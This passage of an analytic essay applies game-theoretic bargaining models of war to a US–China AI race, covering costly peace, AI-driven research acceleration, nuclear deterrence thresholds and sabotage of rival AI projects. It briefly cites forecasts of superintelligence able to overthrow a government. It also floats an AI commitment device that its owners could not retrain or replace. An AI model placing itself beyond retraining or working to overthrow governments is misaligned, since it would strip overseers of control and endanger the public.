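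These costs also make shifts in power more dangerous. In the running example, suppose arms, inspections and talks together use up a share of the benefits every year, and a war would end the need for them. The table shows the most that the rising state's chance of winning can increase in one year without causing war.

| Yearly cost of keeping the peace | Declining state keeps the later surplus | Rising state takes it |
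|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 5% | 20.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 10% | 14.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 20% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

At 20%, peace saves nothing compared with war, so there is no surplus to divide and it no longer matters who makes the offers. Above about 21%, the declining state attacks even if power isn't shifting.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that "costly peace" has caused several wars. In his account, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because it expected containing Iraq to cost more than a war. Peace can also be costly for reasons other than arms. Coe attributes the uprisings in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War to international sanctions, which made it costly for Iraqis to leave the regime in place. He attributes the American War of Independence to British demands for revenue, which reduced the colonists' incentive to produce.

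Coe concludes that some wars may leave both sides better off on average than the peace they replace. Outsiders who prevented such a war by raising its cost could therefore do harm, unless they also lowered the cost of peace. This follows from the model, but it is a poor guide to policy if leaders underestimate the cost of fighting, as Lake thought the US government had done over Iraq. The calculation also covers only the two sides, though a war can greatly harm others.

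Costly peace doesn't remove the commitment problem either. Both sides would prefer to stop arming, and they would fight only because neither can rely on the other to stop. Coe accepts this. He thinks commitment problems and private information explain why rivals do something wasteful, and the relative costs of war and an arms race explain which one they choose.

### Paying a rival to keep arming

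In most models of shifting power, the rising state grows stronger without effort. In *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) instead let the rising state choose in each period whether to pay for more arms, which immediately but only slightly improve its chance of winning. The declining state sees this choice and then makes an offer or goes to war. Nothing is hidden, unlike in Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming.

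A rising state that fights now can stop paying for arms afterwards. To keep the peace, its declining rival therefore has to offer the rising state as much as it could win by fighting, plus the cost of next year's arms. The rival is then funding the build-up that weakens it. It can afford one such payment, but a long build-up requires many, and together they can cost more than a war.

Suppose war would cost the two sides 0.2 a year in total and δ is 0.96. If arms cost the rising state 0.25 a year, a 45-year build-up would lead to war at the start, even though power would shift by only about 1.5 points a year. In the running example, a shift that slow would be safe if keeping the peace cost nothing, even if the rising state made every offer. If arms cost 0.4 a year, a 20-year build-up would be enough to lead to war.

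These are very high costs. If arms spending were below about 0.21 a year, no build-up, however long, would cause war in this way, because the total spending would never reach what the war would destroy. This is nearly the same limit as in Powell's argument, since in both cases war is attractive because it ends the spending. The new result is that the declining state can have this reason to fight even if it spends nothing on arms itself.

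Frendem and colleagues also find a peaceful outcome under the same conditions, which they call a grand bargain. The declining state offers more than the minimum, and the rising state stops arming. With arms at 0.25 a year and the cost of war split evenly, the declining state could permanently keep between 57% and 76% of the benefits. If the rising state armed again, the declining state would go to war to prevent all the later steps, rather than to undo that one. This threat is believable only if many steps remain, so a long build-up makes both war and a settlement possible.

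Their main case is the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. Britain made limited concessions in 1873, 1885 and 1895, but each time Russia kept expanding. Around 1900, new Russian railways towards Afghanistan convinced British officials that the threat to India would soon grow much faster. Some ministers wanted war. Edward Grey, the future foreign secretary, rejected further piecemeal concessions as the worst of both worlds and preferred a general settlement. The two countries signed one in 1907, and Russia dropped its plan for a railway from Tashkent to the Afghan border.

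This fits the theory, but Japan had just defeated Russia, and Britain was increasingly worried about Germany. The agreement also lasted only until the Russian Revolution, so we can't tell whether it would have held. A grand bargain is harder to sustain if the rising state's economy makes it stronger even when it doesn't buy arms. Once that growth exceeds roughly the combined cost of war, the two sides have to renegotiate.

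### Governments with rivals at home

The burden of a peaceful deal can also fall on one group within a country. In another of Powell's models, the balance of power between two states stays fixed, but one state has two domestic factions. The faction in power decides whether to fight. It has to give the other faction a minimum share, λ, of whatever the country has, and keeps the rest while in office.

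Winning a war may help leaders stay in power. Let r be their chance of keeping office in peace and r′ their chance after a victory. If the country would win with probability p, no deal with the foreign rival can satisfy the leaders when

d[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ] < p(1 − d)(r′ − r)(1 − 2λ)

The left side is what the leaders would lose from war's destruction, and the right side is what they would gain by being more secure in office. Suppose the country has a two-in-three chance of winning, war destroys a fifth of everything, and the faction out of power gets 20%. Leaders with an even chance of staying in office would choose war only if victory raised that chance above 81%. If the faction out of power got only 10%, the threshold would fall to about 73%, because losing office would be worse. If the factions always shared equally, this motive for war would disappear.

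If the country had only a one-in-three chance of winning and the losing faction got 20%, the leaders wouldn't have this motive for war even if victory guaranteed their jobs. If the losing faction got 10%, they would have it only if victory raised their chance of staying in office above about 97%. Domestic politics is therefore more dangerous in the declining state, which is still the stronger side in the running example.

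The opposition would gladly promise the leaders a comfortable life out of office in return for avoiding the war, but once in power it would have no reason to keep that promise.

A change of government can also affect the foreign deal itself. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model talks in which one of the governments may lose the next election, and find that this prospect can help or wreck an agreement. Their examples of agreements that a later government might not honour include the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal.

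### What would an AI agreement cost to keep?

The cost of inspectors is unlikely to decide whether an AI agreement survives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a regular budget of a few hundred million euros a year. That is less than a thousandth of the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter estimate five US technology companies are spending on capital in 2026. Even if inspecting data centres cost ten times as much as inspecting nuclear sites, it would be a small expense for two large economies. Giving a rival access to sensitive facilities would be a much greater drawback.

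Spending to keep pace is larger, but still far below the levels in these models. The five companies' spending is about 2.4% of US GDP. If China spent the same share of its own GDP, and all of this spending counted as the cost of an arms race, the total would be about an eighth of what Powell's condition requires at d = 0.2. Most of it shouldn't count, because the companies expect to earn the money back.

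If AI investment pays for itself, a rising state gives up nothing by continuing to invest, so its rival doesn't have to compensate it for the expense. That removes the reason for war in Frendem and colleagues' argument. But it also makes a grand bargain harder, because the rising state would have to give up profitable growth instead of saving money on weapons.

Winning political approval may be the hardest part of bargaining. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon that more easily. China's leaders don't face a vote like that, but they also have to worry about looking weak at home. Both governments could decide that an agreement would benefit their countries on balance and still not want to sign it because of the political damage to themselves.

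## How fast could AI shift power, and what would an attack cost?

Two numbers matter more than the cost of talks: how much the rising state's chance of winning a war changes over time, and the share of the benefits that a war would destroy. Nobody has measured either for AI. Most of the evidence is about what AI models can do, which affects the outcome of a war only if armed forces and economies use the models and that use makes one side stronger relative to the other.

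The last step is demanding. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined military strength. To go from an even chance to 90%, it has to become nine times as strong as its rival. Its relative strength would have to triple every year for two years, or grow by about 25% a year for ten. If strength is more decisive, and the odds depend on the square of relative strength, the state only has to become three times as strong.

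### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The main reason to expect a fast shift is that AI has started to help build its successors. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 (summarised in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

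The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that public models are also quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure.

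In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel changed his mind partly because of mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He accepts that AI has done best where answers are easy to check, but thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a training method that works. A system that can test thousands of ideas would therefore be very useful to those companies even if it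 never produced a new theory.

Other forecasters disagree about the odds, but few dismiss the possibility. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates by simple extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding. The researcher Paul Christiano's forecast is the most relevant to the bargaining model because it is about power. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody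 slows down.

### Reasons to expect a slower shift

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. The next month, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

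Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing a lot of the work just to keep progress at its old pace. Or Anthropic may be speeding up while Google DeepMind isn't.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Their disagreement with Patel is therefore mostly about what AI research requires. AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to write a good paper if the work consists largely of well-defined experiments, but people will remain a bottleneck for longer if someone first has to work out which experiments are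 worth doing.

They also argue that once a model exists, its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the model can do. For example, a model might design a new drug in a day, but clinical trials would still take years.

Weapons have the same problem. Fearon points out in the Perry World House collection that even a brilliant design for a swarm of drones still needs factories, production lines and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. An armed force then has to learn to use the drones. In another chapter, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, expects major economies and militaries to need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

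These delays make it hard to believe that military strength could triple each year, even if AI research speeds up enormously. But they apply much less to software. A state with a new model that finds weaknesses in computer networks could copy it onto thousands of existing machines in a day. So any very fast shift in power would probably start with capabilities that don't need new factories.

### Which side is rising?

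The bargaining model also requires a rising and a declining state, and it isn't obvious which is which. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world's largest AI data centre had about that much in August 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months since. At that pace, the largest site would now match about 1.2 million H100s, and the Huawei site would have about 7% of its computing power.

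By this measure, China is falling further behind. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 1.7 times its present size. If the record capacity for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will more than quadruple by then, and the Huawei site will have about 3% of the capacity of the largest one.

In chip production, by contrast, China is catching up in relative terms, although from very far behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from a factor of 73 in 2026 to 11 in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from a factor of almost 3 to 9. Multiplying the two gives a lead in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

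Neither comparison covers all the computing power each country can use, and neither translates directly into military strength. A country with fewer chips could make up for it by using them better. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might deliberately let the United States reach AGI first, because they expect to use it better. In that case, they wouldn't see themselves as declining and would have little reason to attack the American companies they hoped to learn from.

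### Could gradual progress cause a sudden jump?

Steady improvement in technology can change the balance of power abruptly if it passes a threshold. Nuclear deterrence is the most important example. It depends on an attacker being unable to destroy all the other side's weapons at once. Suppose a state relies on submarines to retaliate, and its rival has the same independent chance of finding each one.

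| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all 10 | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Increasing the chance of finding any one submarine from 80% to 99% raises the chance of finding all ten from 11% to 90%. The threatened state could respond by doubling its number of submarines. The last column shows that this undoes much of the improvement unless the search is nearly perfect.

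Fearon thinks such responses will keep nuclear deterrence intact. To escape deterrence, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The other side could make this harder by using decoys or moving its weapons at random, which even a superintelligent system couldn't predict. And a better missile defence would lead the other side to find ways around it.

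His example is North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended heavily on its size and wealth. Now, he argues, even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let a state conquer a nuclear rival. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by showing how much risk it will accept, so the side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker.

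If Fearon is right, AI will barely change either side's chance of winning a war for national survival. It could change the odds much more in a fight over something less vital. For example, Fearon allows that better targeting could help China disable American forces near Taiwan early in an attack. A state's chance of winning could therefore stay nearly flat for one dispute while rising quickly for another, whereas the model assumes a single chance of winning for all disputes.

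States might also fight over a threshold that doesn't exist. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, and Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Sarah Kreps concludes that the dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. In the models where the power shift is known, a faster shift is always more dangerous. Kreps reaches the opposite conclusion because she sees misjudgement as the main danger.

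### Two years or ten

Suppose two sides start with an even chance of winning a war, and one side's chance then rises steadily to 90%. Under the multi-period condition, no deal can hold if that side's future chance, discounted to today, exceeds its current chance plus d/(1 − d). The calculations below use δ = 0.96.

| Time taken to rise from 50% to 90% | Discounted chance at the end | War destroys 20% (limit 0.75) | War destroys 30% (limit 0.93) |
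|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.83 | No deal can hold | A deal can hold |
| Ten years | 0.60 | A deal can hold | A deal can hold |

If the shift in power takes two years, rivals can renegotiate peacefully only if a war would destroy more than about 25% of the benefits. Over ten years, that threshold falls to about 9%, so a slower shift leaves much more room for error in estimating how much a war would destroy.

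If war destroys a share d of the benefits, and d is at least a third, the condition can't hold when the two states start evenly matched, however fast power shifts. Even if the rising state becomes certain to win a later war, its rival can still get d by negotiating, as long as it keeps the surplus from avoiding that war. If the rival attacks today, it can expect half of what the war leaves, or (1 − d)/2. The two amounts are equal when d is a third, and negotiating gives the rival more when d is larger, so it gains nothing by attacking.

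The ceiling is lower the stronger the rising state already is, because its rival has less to lose from a further rise. If the rising state's chance of winning today is p, the ceiling is (1 − p)/(2 − p). That is 40% in the running example, where p starts at one in three, and 25% if p is already two in three.

Nuclear war would probably destroy well over a third of the benefits, so the result seems to rule out preventive war between the United States and China. There are three problems with relying on it.

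First, it assumes the declining state keeps the later surplus. If the rising state makes all the offers, the declining state can expect only its war value later, which is small if war would be very destructive. Peace then depends on whether the rising state can compensate it for the decline as it happens. From an even start at d = 1/3, the rising state can compensate for only about 4 points a year, and the two-year scenario requires 20.

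| Share of benefits that war destroys | Shortest peaceful rise from 50% to 90% if the declining state keeps the later surplus | Shortest peaceful rise if the rising state makes every offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 years | 16 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 13 years |
| 30% | No minimum | 10.6 years |
| 50% | No minimum | 6.5 years |
| 80% | No minimum | 2.2 years |

At both 20% and 30%, a ten-year rise is safe in the middle column but leads to war in the last. The costs of war do much more to prevent it if the declining state expects to keep some of what peace saves.

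Another problem is that d is a share of all present and future benefits, so temporary damage adds little to it. At δ = 0.96, a war that halved the benefits for five years, followed by a full recovery, would have a d of only about 9%. For d to reach a third, a war would have to wipe out all the benefits for ten years. Many catastrophic wars therefore fall below the ceiling. Rapid growth from AI would lower d further, because most of the benefits would then come after the recovery.

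The ceiling also assumes that war will be just as destructive after the shift, but AI could change that too. Suppose a war today would destroy 40% of the benefits because both sides can retaliate, but in two years the rising state will be able to disarm its rival, giving it a 90% chance of winning a war that destroys only 10%. The declining state can secure 30% of all the benefits by fighting now, and the rising state's option to fight in two years is worth 75% of them today. Those claims add up to 105%, so no deal can satisfy both, even though a war today would destroy 40% of the benefits. The argument over nuclear deterrence matters because if AI undermined deterrence, it would both raise the rising state's chance of winning and make war less destructive.

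The same test applies to forecasts, because rivals who know only the odds of a jump in power behave as if a shift of the average size were certain. A generous assumption about the technology is that an intelligence explosion would raise one state's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. A 20% chance of that within two years, close to Erdil's forecast, is an average rise of about four percentage points a year. At d = 0.2, this exceeds the limit of about three points that applies when the rising state makes every offer. But if the declining state keeps the later surplus, a deal is ruled out only if the chance of an immediate jump is above about 62%, which is higher than the lower bound Kokotajlo gave.

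### Attacking AI projects instead of going to war

Delaney, who applied Fearon's explanations of war to AI, thinks superintelligence would create an especially severe commitment problem. A state that breaks a treaty usually loses some trade and military cooperation, which gives it at least a weak reason to keep its word. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore those losses. Its rivals might be happy to share the wealth from superintelligence, but they would have to trust that state not to use the superintelligence against them.

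One possible remedy is an AI system that refuses to help its own government overpower other countries. This would be a real commitment only if rivals could check how the system behaves and its owners couldn't retrain or replace it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance because each can sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

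*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises several objections. There is no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. A state could also prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence first, so the threat of one might make it hurry. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and be ready to fight over ambiguous evidence.

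The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak for another reason. Nuclear retaliation deters partly because it would be so destructive, while sabotage appeals to states because it destroys little. In the model, an attack is more likely when it does less damage (a lower d). If an attack could settle the rivalry as a war would, but destroyed only 1% of the benefits, a sudden shift in power of just over one percentage point would be enough to rule out every deal. The risk of escalation raises that threshold. If the attack also had a one-in-twenty chance of leading to a war that destroyed half the benefits, the average loss would be 3.5% and the threshold would be about 3.6 points.

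A real attack would more likely delay a shift than settle the rivalry. Suppose two evenly matched states share the benefits equally, and next year one will have a 90% chance of winning a war. At d = 0.2, its rival's share would fall from 0.50 to 0.28 a year, even if the rival kept the later surplus. Each year of delay is then worth up to 0.22 of a year's benefits to the rival.

| Length of the delay | Value today to the declining state | Can the rising state pay that much this year? |
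|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.21 | Yes |
| Two years | 0.41 | Yes |
| Three years | 0.61 | No, it has only 0.50 |

The declining state would lose about 2.5 years of benefits on average in an all-out war, so it might well attempt sabotage where it would never start a war. But the rising state could offer it enough to prevent an attack that would cause only a short delay.

Delay might also prevent a larger war. In the earlier scenarios, stretching a rise in power from two years to ten made a peaceful deal possible at d = 0.2. Sabotage that slowed a shift this much could remove the reason for a full preventive war, as long as the sabotage itself didn't start one. But each attack would probably make the two sides less willing to negotiate, and the attacker might have to repeat the sabotage for years.

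RAND researchers have mostly looked at how to make attacks less attractive. Mueller groups a state's options into protecting its AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring rivals and rewarding them for holding back. Protection is expensive, may slow the state's own progress, and does little good if other weak points remain exposed. A threat to retaliate only against the attacker's AI projects may not deter a state that is losing the race, since that state may welcome a setback to both sides. No threat works well against an attacker that expects to remain unidentified.

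Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making AI projects, and the systems that support them, resilient enough to survive an attack. In the delay example, recovering in one year instead of three would cut the value of the attack from 0.61 to 0.21. Resilience has an advantage over threats because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding when a rival has gone too far. But it would also protect a project that another state had good reason to fear.

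*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) finds preventive war more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop a rival from getting one. The bargaining model suggests one reason. Suppose a monopoly gives its owner a 90% chance of winning a war, and a rival's AGI will reduce this to 50%. At d = 0.2, that shift must take at least 8.7 years to pass peacefully, compared with 4.5 years for a rival's rise from 50% to 90%. The first shift must be slower because a monopolist can already expect 72% of the benefits by fighting. Even if its rival concedes everything during the shift, it gains only another 28 percentage points, compared with 60 for an evenly matched state.

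The monopolist might also expect a war to do it less damage because its rival is still weak, which would increase the danger. But if Fearon is right that AGI can't overcome nuclear weapons, a monopoly wouldn't give its owner a 90% chance of defeating a nuclear power.

### More than two players

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race with the United States and China as its two main players. But companies build the most advanced American models, and their decisions affect how fast power shifts. A government can't offer to slow that shift unless it can control them. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory. If so, they might fear American AI less, but they would also have less reason to believe an American promise about it.

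Companies could join an agreement as well as obstruct it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards to make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets. The standards would help rivals see a shift in power coming, but they wouldn't stop a state from demanding more once it was stronger.

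If the United States and China agreed on how to divide the gains from AI, a third country left out of the deal might still expect to lose from it. That country might be able to sabotage an AI project even if it had no chance of winning a war against either of them. A lasting deal would have to give it more than it could gain by attacking. If nobody could tell who was responsible for an attack, the United States and China might also wrongly blame each other.

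Fearon worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons than about a war between great powers. Such weapons could harm both the United States and China without making either more likely to defeat the other. The two countries would therefore have a common interest in limiting access to them, even while they competed over everything else.
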